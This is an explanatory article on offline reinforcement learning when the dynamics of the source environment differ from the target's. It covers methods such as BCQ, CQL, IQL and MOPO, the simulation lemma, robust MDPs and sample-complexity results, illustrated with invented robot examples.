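# Offline reinforcement learning when the environment changes: dynamics shift and the D4RL benchmark

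## What offline reinforcement learning is, and two ways its data can mislead

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to act from a fixed dataset of past interaction, without collecting more data during training. The dataset might record the movements of a walking robot, or the treatments that doctors gave in an intensive care unit and how their patients fared. The learning algorithm uses these records to derive a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which then runs in a live environment. Older papers call the field batch reinforcement learning.

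The dataset can mislead the algorithm in two ways. It may contain few or no examples of the actions the new policy would take. It may also come from an environment that responds differently from the one where the policy will run. For example, a robot may now carry a load, or a new patient may react more strongly to a drug than earlier patients did. Researchers call this difference a dynamics shift. Most offline methods deal with the missing examples and assume no dynamics shift occurs. Much of the research on both problems uses D4RL, a public collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues introduced in *D4RL* (2020).

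### States, actions and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, define it by six parts:

- the states $s$, which for a walking robot are its joint angles and velocities;
- the actions $a$, such as the torques of its motors;
- the dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
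- the distribution $d_0(s)$ of starting states;
- the reward $r(s,a)$, a number that scores each step;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

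Most of the methods below work through Q-values. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The Bellman backup turns this equation into an update. The algorithm takes one transition $(s, a, r, s')$ from the data, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It computes $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. In modern systems, a neural network produces the estimates. Q-learning sets $a'$ to the action with the highest estimated value in $s'$. Actor-critic methods train a separate network, the actor, to choose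 $a'$, and call the network that estimates values the critic.

Besides the reward, the backup therefore depends on the next action $a'$, which comes from the policy being trained, and the next state $s'$, which comes from the data. State-action shift affects the backup through $a'$, and dynamics shift affects it through $s'$.

### Learning by trial and learning from a log

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. Off-policy methods also reuse a buffer of transitions collected by earlier versions of the policy, but they keep adding new ones. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, collected once by a behaviour policy, which may be a person, a program or a mixture of both. The learned policy acts in the environment only after training has ended.

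Offline reinforcement learning is attractive because trials can be expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues rule out trying a partly trained policy on patients. Trials are more feasible with robots, but a household robot would need to practice every skill in many different homes. An offline method could instead reuse everything the robot had ever recorded.

The drawback is that the algorithm can learn only from the log. If no record shows a route to high reward, there may be no way to discover one. To do better than the behaviour policy, a new policy must also act differently from it somewhere, so training has to estimate the results of actions that nobody took. Ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on.

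### State-action shift

State-action shift is a difference between the states and actions that the learned policy visits and those in the dataset. It can occur even when the environment has not changed. The harm begins during training. Suppose, for example, that the dataset contains only two actions for some state $s'$, worth 5 and 6. A third action is really worth 1, but the network has no training example for it. The network's estimate for that action therefore depends on how it extrapolates, and in this case the estimate is 12.

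1. A transition in the log leads from $s$ to $s'$. The backup for $s$ needs the value of the best action in $s'$, and uses 12 where it should use 6.
2. The estimate for $s$ rises too high. Later backups carry the error to the states that lead to $s$, and so on backwards.
3. Training pushes the policy towards high estimates, so the policy now chooses the third action in $s'$.
4. An online agent would try the action, receive 1 and correct its estimate. Offline, no trial takes place and the estimate stays at 12.

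The extrapolation errors need not be positive on average for this to happen, because taking the maximum over many noisy estimates favours those that are too high. In online learning, this can even help by leading the agent to try the actions whose values are least certain.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it is. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, they trained two DDPG agents side by side on the same growing dataset. One agent collected the data, while the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial. A larger and more varied dataset of a million transitions did not fix the problem. When trained on a million transitions from an expert, the agent soon began choosing actions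 the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

The estimates can be far too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares predicted with actual returns on a D4RL dataset from a half-trained Hopper policy. Even with a common safeguard, taking the lower of two networks' estimates, the prediction was about 26 trillion too high. The paper also reports results for soft actor-critic, another standard online method, trained on the same kind of data from three simulated robots. It scored −4.3, 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Behaviour cloning, which only imitates the logged actions, scored 36.1, 29.0 and 6.6.

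Unfamiliar states cause trouble later than unfamiliar actions do. Kumar and colleagues point out that the backup never evaluates an unlogged state, since every $s'$ comes from the dataset. But once the policy is running, its actions can take it to states missing from the log, where it has little basis for choosing what to do, and one mistake there tends to lead to others.

### The main remedies

Many methods try to keep the value estimates or the policy close to what the data can support. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most of them into methods that train the policy to stay near the logged actions, methods that restrict which actions may enter the backup, and pessimistic methods, which give low values to whatever the dataset covers poorly. Five methods recur in research on dynamics shift.

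Fujimoto and his co-authors proposed **BCQ** (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) alongside their experiments. A generative model trained on the log generates candidate actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken in the current state. A second network can adjust each candidate slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. The method is equivalent to imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when there are many candidates and adjustment is unrestricted.

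**TD3+BC** achieves a similar result by adding one term to TD3, an online actor-critic method. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) trained TD3's policy to maximise $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$, where $a$ is the logged action. The squared term penalises actions that differ from the logged ones, and $\lambda$ rescales the Q-values so that the balance between the two terms does not depend on the size of the rewards. TD3+BC's scores on 15 D4RL datasets totalled 979, compared with 764 for their rerun of CQL and 595 for behaviour cloning. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a de facto standard baseline. Fujimoto and Gu also reported that, with every offline method they tested, a trained policy with a good average score could still do badly in some episodes.

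**CQL** (conservative Q-learning) changes the value estimates instead of constraining the policy. While fitting the Q-values, it lowers the estimates for actions the current policy is likely to choose and raises those for actions in the log. Kumar and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if this adjustment is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. In the Hopper comparison above, CQL's prediction was about 7 too low.

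**IQL** (implicit Q-learning) never uses the value of an unlogged action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits a value $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of the Q-values of the logged actions, a kind of average that gives high values more weight. The backup uses $r + \gamma V(s')$, which does not depend on a next action $a'$. The final policy imitates the logged actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$ so that better actions count for more.

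**MOPO** (model-based offline policy optimization) learns a model of the dynamics. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) train several networks to predict the next state and reward, then train the policy on these predictions. They subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $u$ is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts. The policy can thus leave the logged data, but it receives less reward where the predictions are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same penalty to policies for real robots.

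### Dynamics shift

All five methods control how far the policy or its estimates stray from the data, but none checks whether the recorded outcomes would occur again. They assume that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to $s'$ with the same probability when the policy is in use as it did when the data were collected.

Dynamics shift violates that assumption. It is a difference between the dynamics that produced the training data and those in which the policy runs. The source is the environment that supplied most or all of the data, and the target is the one in which the policy has to perform. In *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022), the two share the same states, actions, rewards and starting states, and differ only in their dynamics, $T'$ in the source and $T$ in the target. *DARA* formally defines a shift as existing if the policy can reach even one transition whose probability, as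 estimated from the dataset, differs from its probability in the target.

Read strictly, that definition also includes ordinary sampling error, because a finite log of a random process almost never reproduces the exact probabilities, even when it comes from the target environment itself. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their analysis that the dynamics are deterministic. Unlike a real difference between environments, sampling error shrinks as the log grows.

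Fujimoto and colleagues show why in the BCQ paper, with two results for problems with finitely many states and actions. First, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values for an implied process, in which the probability of each next state is its frequency in the data. If the log shows an action 100 times in some state, and a fall follows 10 times, the implied process gives the fall a probability of 0.1. Second, the data give a policy its correct value under every possible reward function only if these frequencies match the real probabilities wherever the policy goes. More data bring the frequencies closer to the probabilities of the environment that produced the log, which are the wrong ones if the target's dynamics differ. CQL has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues showed that it maximises the return in the process implied by the dataset, minus a penalty for departing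 from the behaviour policy. Liu and colleagues add that when the dataset comes from a different source, the backup on source data differs from the correct backup for the target at some states and actions, even if the policy never leaves the logged actions.

### A robot with two gaits

An invented example separates the two problems. A robot has to cross a room and can use a fast gait or a slow one. The slow gait never fails and earns a reward of 6. The fast gait earns 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls. The robot falls in 10% of fast crossings in the source environment and 50% in the target environment, where the floor is slippery.

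| Gait | Chance of a fall, source | Expected reward, source | Chance of a fall, target | Expected reward, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Slow | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the log holds a thousand crossings with each gait, all from the source. Coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the relevant states and actions, is then excellent. The estimate for the fast gait will very probably lie within 0.2 of the source's true value of 9, and a policy based on it will choose the fast gait. In the target, that policy earns 5 on average where it could have earned 6, even though no network has extrapolated and no action is missing from the data.

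The remedies for state-action shift do not prevent the mistake. BCQ's generative model generates both gaits, since both are common in the log, and BCQ then selects the fast one because its Q-value is higher. IQL gives each fast crossing $e^{3\beta}$ times the weight of a slow one, which is a factor of about 20 at $\beta = 1$. CQL's penalty is the same for a policy that always uses the fast gait as for one that always uses the slow gait, because the log contains equal numbers of both. Increasing the penalty moves the policy towards the even mixture in the log, but never makes it favour the slow gait.

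MOPO is a partial exception. Its penalty grows with the predicted spread of outcomes, and a gait that sometimes ends in a fall has a wide spread however much data there is. A large enough penalty would make MOPO choose the slow gait. But this would be luck, because the penalty reflects randomness in the source and would be just as large if the target's floor were not slippery at all.

The example also shows that a dynamics shift need not lower performance. The fast gait remains the better choice as long as its chance of a fall stays below 0.4. If that chance were 0.3 in the target environment, the learned estimate of 9 would be wrong by 2, but the policy would still choose correctly. A shift lowers performance when it changes which action is best, so the size of the shift is an unreliable guide to the size of the loss.

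### Changes that are not dynamics shifts

Other parts of the decision process can change too, with different consequences for the old data.

When only the reward changes, the recorded outcomes remain accurate. If the robot's owner stops caring about speed, the frequencies of falls in the log are still correct, and anyone who knows the new reward can recompute the rewards in the log. Yu and colleagues built two such tests, leaving the physics unchanged. They took logs of a simulated cheetah running and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping, and they took logs of a simulated ant running straight ahead and rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO reached an average return of about 4,017 on the jumping task, more than twice the return of the best episode in the log. The difficulty in that task was state-action shift, since good jumping requires movements that are missing from the log.

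A change in the starting-state distribution $d_0$ also leaves the recorded outcomes valid. A robot that now starts on its side obeys the same physics, but it may pass through states that the log covers poorly.

When the policy cannot see the state directly, Levine and colleagues add an emission function $E(o|s)$ to the model, which gives the probability of each observation $o$ in state $s$. Remounting a camera at a new angle changes $E$ but not the dynamics. However, engineers often treat sensor readings as if they were the state, and then a change in the sensors can look in the data like a change in the dynamics.

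### Why robots and patients are the usual examples

Trial and error on robots and patients is risky, so designers have good reason to learn from logs. But individual robots and patients differ, so a log from one is an imperfect guide to how another will respond. In the medical example given by Liu and colleagues, data on any one patient are scarce, while data on other patients with the same condition are easier to find. The goal of treatment is the same for all of them, but their bodies respond differently. For robots, Liu and colleagues change the mass and joints of simulated walkers, and they also use a four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom, both in simulation and in reality.

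Borrowing data from another environment is tempting when target data is scarce. When Liu and colleagues reduced the target data for a simulated walker, offline learning performed much worse. Much recent work therefore combines a large source dataset with a small target dataset, a setting that *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and other papers call off-dynamics offline reinforcement learning. The algorithm cannot interact with either environment during training. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main difficulty as benefiting from the plentiful source data without also learning outcomes that are wrong for the target.

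## What theory says about the loss

How much return a policy loses to a dynamics shift depends on how much worse outcomes are in the target environment than in the recorded data, and on how many steps the difference affects. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their 2002 work on exploration to bound the error from planning with an imperfect model. For a dynamics shift, the source environment takes the place of the model.

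### The simulation lemma

A fixed policy has expected return $J'$ in the source environment and $J$ in the target. The two environments share their rewards, starting states and discount factor. $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$ onwards in the target.

Now imagine a run that follows the source dynamics $T'$ for its first $k$ transitions and the target dynamics $T$ from then on. Call its expected return $J_k$. Then $J_0 = J$, and $J_k$ approaches $J'$ as $k$ grows. The runs behind $J_k$ and $J_{k+1}$ differ in a single transition, the one that leaves state $s_k$. Both continue in the target afterwards, so the next state $s'$ is worth $V(s')$ in either case:

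$$J_{k+1} - J_k = \gamma^{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_k,a_k}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T'}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')\right]$$

Adding these differences over all $k$ makes the intermediate returns cancel, a step called telescoping, and leaves

$$J' - J = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_k,a_k}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T'}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')\right]$$

The equation is exact, and its outer average is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the source. The gap in return is a discounted sum of one-step differences in expected next value, so a change in the dynamics affects the return only at those states and actions, and only if it changes the expected value of the next state.

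To turn this into a bound, we need a measure of how far apart two sets of dynamics are. The usual choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and moving a share $\epsilon$ of the probability to other next states changes the expected value by at most $\epsilon\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon$ as the largest total variation distance between $T'$ and $T$ at any state and action, the result is

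$$|J' - J| \le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind of bound, starting from the Bellman equation instead.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound contains the square of this horizon. One factor comes from how much future value depends on each transition, and the other from the number of transitions affected. An error in the reward involves only one factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, misjudging every reward by 0.01 changes the return by at most 1, while the bound allows a total variation distance of 0.01 in the dynamics to change it by up to 99.

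### A walker that can fall

A walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It never falls in the source environment, but in the target it falls with probability $p$ after each step, which makes its expected discounted return there $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. The total variation distance between the source and target dynamics is $p$. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Chance of a fall per step in the target | Return | True loss | Loss allowed by the bound |
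|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |

A 1% chance of falling at each transition halves the return because the horizon is long. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same chance would lower the return only from 10 to about 9.2.

The bound is nearly exact for the smallest shift and useless for the largest, where it allows a loss of 495 from a return of only 100. The slack comes from the value the bound assigns to a walker that is still upright. In the telescoped sum, at a 1% fall chance, each transition risks losing that walker's value in the target environment, 50.3, and the sum equals the true loss of 49.7. The bound uses 100 instead of 50.3, which would be correct only if a walker that avoided one fall could never fall again.

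Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the slack in terms of probability. The standard argument lets the state distributions in the two environments drift apart by another $\epsilon$ at every step. After 200 steps at 1%, they would differ by 200% of the available probability. In fact the two distributions still share at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ of their probability after $t$ steps, which is 13% in this case. Using that fact, Lobel and Parr proved a tighter bound. For identical rewards between 0 and 1, it is

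$$|J' - J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

This bound equals the falling walker's loss exactly. The proof that no better bound exists uses the same construction, a rewarding state that sometimes transitions to a worthless one. The walker is therefore the worst case for a shift of its size, and the loss from a 1% shift can be much smaller than 49.7 if the displaced probability goes to states that are nearly as good.

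### Lost return and avoidable loss

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two environments. Someone deploying a policy may care more about how much worse the policy trained on the source is than the best policy for the target. If every possible policy falls 1% of the time in the target, the walker loses 49.7, but better training could not have prevented that loss.

Lobel and Parr show how to use a bound on the change in a policy's return between environments to bound how far the source's best policy falls short of the target's best policy in the target. In the source, the source's best policy does at least as well as the target's best policy. Its shortfall in the target is therefore at most the change in its own return between the environments plus the change in the return of the target's best policy. In the worst case, this is twice the bound for a single policy.

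The robot with two gaits illustrates the difference. Its fast gait was worth 9 in the source and 5 on the target's slippery floor, and its slow gait was worth 6 in both. The errors add up to $4 + 0 = 4$, but the avoidable loss was $6 - 5 = 1$. Both kinds of bound are upper limits, so the actual loss in a particular case can be smaller.

The lemma also takes the largest distance over all states and actions, including those the policy never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version with two terms, one for the learned model's error and one for the divergence between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. In an offline setting, these terms correspond roughly to dynamics shift and state-action shift.

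### Why total variation says little about simulators

Most robot simulators are deterministic, so a state and an action lead to one next state. If a heavier leg moves that next state by even a micrometre, the old and new distributions share no outcomes and their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the leg were missing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the simple bound then allows a loss of 9,900, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows 99 out of a possible 100, which is everything except the first reward.

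The telescoped equation does not have this defect, because it depends on the value of the next state and not on its identity. Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states, and that the shift moves each next state by at most $\delta$. Every one-step difference is then at most $L\delta$, and

$$|J' - J| \le \frac{\gamma L \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

For example, if the return changes by at most 20 per metre and the shift moves each next state by a millimetre, the loss is at most about 2. Lobel and Parr cite earlier work by Asadi and colleagues that bounds the error over many steps for dynamics that are smooth in this sense.

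This approach relies on $V$ being smooth, which it may not be. Near the point where a robot tips over, two postures a millimetre apart may have values of 100 and 0. Then $L$ is 100,000 per metre, and the bound is back at 9,900. $L$ could be much smaller along the path of a robot that stays well away from the tipping point, but $V$ is the value in the target environment, and we can't determine it from a source log.

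Liu and colleagues cover both cases in *DARA* with a general distance $d_{\mathcal F}$, called an integral probability metric. It is the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen family $\mathcal{F}$. The family must contain $V$. If it contains all functions within fixed limits, the distance is total variation, up to a constant factor. If it contains only functions with a limited slope, small displacements give small distances.

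### Sampling error and shift

So far we have used the exact source dynamics, but an offline algorithm can only estimate them from logged data. Lemma 3 in *DARA* applies the telescoped equation to this estimate, $\hat T'$. For any policy, the return in the model learned from source data equals the true return in the target plus the discounted sum of one-step differences between $\hat T'$ and $T$.

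Liu and colleagues then split the distance between the source estimate and the truth by going through $\hat T$, the dynamics estimated from whatever target data exist:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\hat T', T) \le d_{\mathcal F}(\hat T', \hat T) + d_{\mathcal F}(\hat T, T)$$

The term $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat T, T)$ is sampling error, which shrinks as the target log grows. The term $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat T', \hat T)$ measures the shift, and more source data does not remove it.

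In the two-gait example, the fast gait fails in 10% of source crossings and 50% of target crossings. With 1,000 source crossings and 20 target crossings, the shift term is about 0.4, and the target estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. Increasing the source crossings to a million would not change the shift term, but increasing the target crossings to 2,000 would reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

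MOPO's guarantee assumes that the penalty for uncertain predictions is at least as large as the model's error. Liu and colleagues argue that this assumption is too restrictive when the model is learned from source data.

The split also has a practical limit, because an algorithm can compare $\hat T'$ with $\hat T$ only where both logs have coverage. Under the deterministic dynamics that Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis, a single target record is enough to determine the outcome of one action in one state. Where the target log has no records, the target estimate is extrapolated and the shift is unknown. DARA uses the split to justify penalties on source rewards, so the quality of those penalties depends on how much of the relevant states and actions the small target log covers.

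### Planning for the worst case

With no target data at all, an algorithm cannot measure the shift, but it can prepare for a range of possible shifts. Robust Markov decision processes formalise this idea. The designer chooses an uncertainty set, which for each state and action contains every next-state distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the source dynamics:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{P : D(P,\, T'(\cdot|s,a)) \le \rho\}$$

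Here $D$ is a measure of distance such as total variation. The value of a policy is now its return in the worst environment in the set, and the goal is to find the policy whose worst return is highest. The Bellman backup changes accordingly:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

Taking the minimum over a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. For a walker that falls 1% of the time in the source environment, a radius of 0.04 raises the chance of falling to 5%, and the backup converges to a value of 16.8 instead of 50.3.

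The minimum ranges over environments that supplied no data, but the algorithm can still compute it from the source log. For total variation, it has an equivalent form, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, state as follows:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{P}[V] = \max_{\alpha}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{T'}[\min(V,\alpha)] - \rho\,(\alpha - \min V)\right\}$$

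The number $\alpha$ caps the values of the best next states and lies between the lowest and highest values of $V$. The only expectation on the right-hand side is over the source dynamics. For the walker, a fallen state is worth 0 and an upright state is worth $v$. The best cap is $v$, which gives $(1-p-\rho)v$, the same value as when the chance of falling rises from $p$ to $p+\rho$.

### Robustness and pessimism

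Pessimism about coverage also lowers values, but its penalties can shrink as the dataset grows because they account for errors in estimating the source environment. More source data doesn't reduce the difference between the source and the target, so the radius of a robust method's uncertainty set has to reflect the expected shift, however large the dataset is.

An offline algorithm may need both. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combine them in a single backup:

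$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - b(s,a),\; 0\right\}$$

The set $\hat{\mathcal P}_{s,a}$ contains the dynamics estimated from the log and others near them. The penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records for that state and action, and it is largest where there are none. With a million records of the fast gait, $b$ is almost zero, but the minimum over $\hat{\mathcal P}_{s,a}$ still accounts for a slippery floor.

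### Choosing the set

The guarantee covers only environments inside the set, so it may not apply to the target environment if the radius is too small. If the radius is too large, the policy achieves a lower return because it also guards against changes that do not happen.

Shi and Chi measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. It is infinite if the new dynamics allow an outcome that was impossible in the old ones. In the two-gait example, a set of dynamics within a finite distance of the source can include some where the fast gait fails more often, but none where the slow gait fails, because it never failed in the source. The slippery floor is at a distance of 0.51.

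- With a radius of 0.2, the fast gait still looks better in the worst case. The policy chooses it and earns 5 on the slippery floor, where the slow gait would have earned 6.
- With a radius of 0.51, the policy chooses the slow gait, which is right for the slippery floor. If the floor turns out to be dry after all, the policy earns 6 where it could have earned 9.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. The slippery floor lies at a total variation distance of 0.4, but a total variation set of that radius also includes environments in which the slow gait fails 40% of the time. If a fall earns nothing, the slow gait's worst case is 3.6 and the fast gait's is 5, so the robust policy chooses the fast gait. It earns the guaranteed 5 on the slippery floor, but the slow gait would have earned more there. With this type of set, the robust policy chooses the slow gait only if the radius is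 above 0.75.

Part of the difficulty comes from an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the worst case vary independently for each state and action. All the robust results below that use these sets rely on it to keep the computation manageable. But real changes are usually linked. If a robot's body gets heavier, for example, all its movements are affected in related ways. A rectangular set therefore contains many combinations of changes that no single body could produce.

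Deterministic simulators are also a problem here, because a Kullback-Leibler set of any finite radius around a deterministic source contains only that source, and a total variation set with a radius below 1 contains no other deterministic dynamics. Changing a joint or a mass in such a simulator therefore puts it outside the set for which the theorem holds. Tests on the changed simulator can still show whether robust training helps in practice.

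### How much data a robust policy needs

Most theorems in this area are about sample complexity, the number of records needed to come within a chosen accuracy $\eta$ of the best possible worst-case return. They all assume the designer has already fixed the radius.

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, studied total variation sets in problems too large for a table of values. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, learns one function for the Q-values and another that supplies the number needed to solve the worst-case problem at each state and action. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

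- The dataset covers whatever any policy might visit in the source. For each state and action, the ratio of a policy's visits to the data's visits has a fixed limit, $\sqrt{C}$.
- The chosen class of functions can represent the result of a robust backup, at least approximately.
- The class of auxiliary functions can nearly solve the worst-case problem.
- There is a fail state, with zero reward and no escape, in every environment in the set. A robot that has collapsed and cannot get up is an example.

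Apart from errors due to the function classes and to stopping after finitely many iterations, the shortfall in worst-case return is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of records, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the sizes of the two classes of functions. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. So does halving the radius, which is odd, because a tiny radius should bring the problem close to ordinary offline learning. Panaganti and colleagues attribute the extra factor of $1/\rho^2$ in the data requirement to robustness.

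The later work by Shi, Li and colleagues indicates that this cost is not inherent in total variation sets. They considered problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and assumed a generative model, a simulator that supplies equally many independent samples of every action in every state. Ignoring logarithms, and for small enough $\eta$, the number of samples needed is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\, \rho\}\,\eta^2}$$

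Their lower bound matches this for almost the full range of radii. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$ samples, so learning a robust policy never needs more by this measure. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it needs about a tenth as many. This is plausibly because the worst case can send the process to its worst state at any step, which shortens the effective horizon.

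The result depends on the shape of the set. For sets based on the chi-square divergence, which averages squared relative changes in probability, Shi and colleagues found that a radius around 1 raises the requirement by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in this example. They extended their upper bounds to fixed datasets, but only under uniform coverage, meaning that every action in every state appears in the data with some minimum frequency.

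Hospital and robot logs rarely cover everything. Shi and Chi require only partial coverage, in problems with finitely many states and actions and independent records from the source. The log must include the states and actions that the best robust policy would reach in any environment in the set. A coefficient $C^*$ measures how well it does so. For a small enough $\eta$, their algorithm needs of order

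$$\frac{S\,C^*}{P_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\rho^2\,\eta^2}$$

records, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in the source. If that transition is a fall with a 1% chance, the factor $1/P_{\min}$ is 100. Rare failures are the outcomes that a Kullback-Leibler set can inflate, so the log has to contain enough of them to estimate their frequency. Shi and Chi also proved that for radii near $\log(1/P_{\min})$ no algorithm can reduce the requirement by more than a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

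For larger problems, *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) describes the dynamics with $d$ features and develops a pessimistic algorithm for total variation uncertainty sets. The algorithm needs only minimal assumptions about data coverage and improves on earlier sample requirements by at least a factor of about $d$.

In all these theorems, policies are compared by their worst-case performance over a set of dynamics chosen beforehand. A source log can help estimate the centre of the set, but it contains no information about the right radius, which has to come from engineering knowledge or target data.

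### When source data help

When some target data are available, the theoretical question becomes whether adding a source log reduces the number of target records needed. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that has a source log and can also act in the target. The two environments share their rewards and have $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps.

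Their first theorem shows that, without further information about the shift, any algorithm may need on the order of $H^3SA/\eta^2$ target samples, the same as a learner with no source log, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This holds even if the target is known to lie within a small total variation distance of the source, provided that distance is at least $48\eta/H^2$ and $\eta$ is at most 1/48. For episodes of $H = 100$ steps and an accuracy of $\eta = 0.02$, the minimum distance is about 0.0001.

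The simulation lemma still applies in such a case, so the source log can provide a good starting policy, but improving that policy further is difficult. A target that differs by one part in ten thousand may have a slightly different best policy, and finding out whether it does takes about as many target samples as learning from scratch. The theorem describes the worst case, and Qu and colleagues consider the difficult examples behind it rare in practice, because real shifts do not usually depend on the desired accuracy.

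Their positive theorem excludes those examples with three assumptions. At each state and action, the dynamics are either identical in the two environments or differ by at least a known amount $\beta$. Some policy can reach every state and action in the target with at least a known probability $\kappa$. And the source log contains plenty of records for every state and action. The algorithm first explores the target to find out where the dynamics have changed, then uses source data for the unchanged part and collects target data for the rest. It needs of order

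$$\min\left\{\frac{H^3SA}{\eta^2},\; \frac{H^3|\mathcal{B}|}{\eta^2} + \frac{H^2S^2A}{(\kappa\beta)^2}\right\}$$

target samples, where $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of state-action pairs with changed dynamics. If 5% of the pairs have changed and high accuracy is required, the saving approaches a factor of 20. If $\kappa\beta$ is too small for the accuracy required, the algorithm ignores the source log, which protects it from negative transfer, a result made worse by adding source data.

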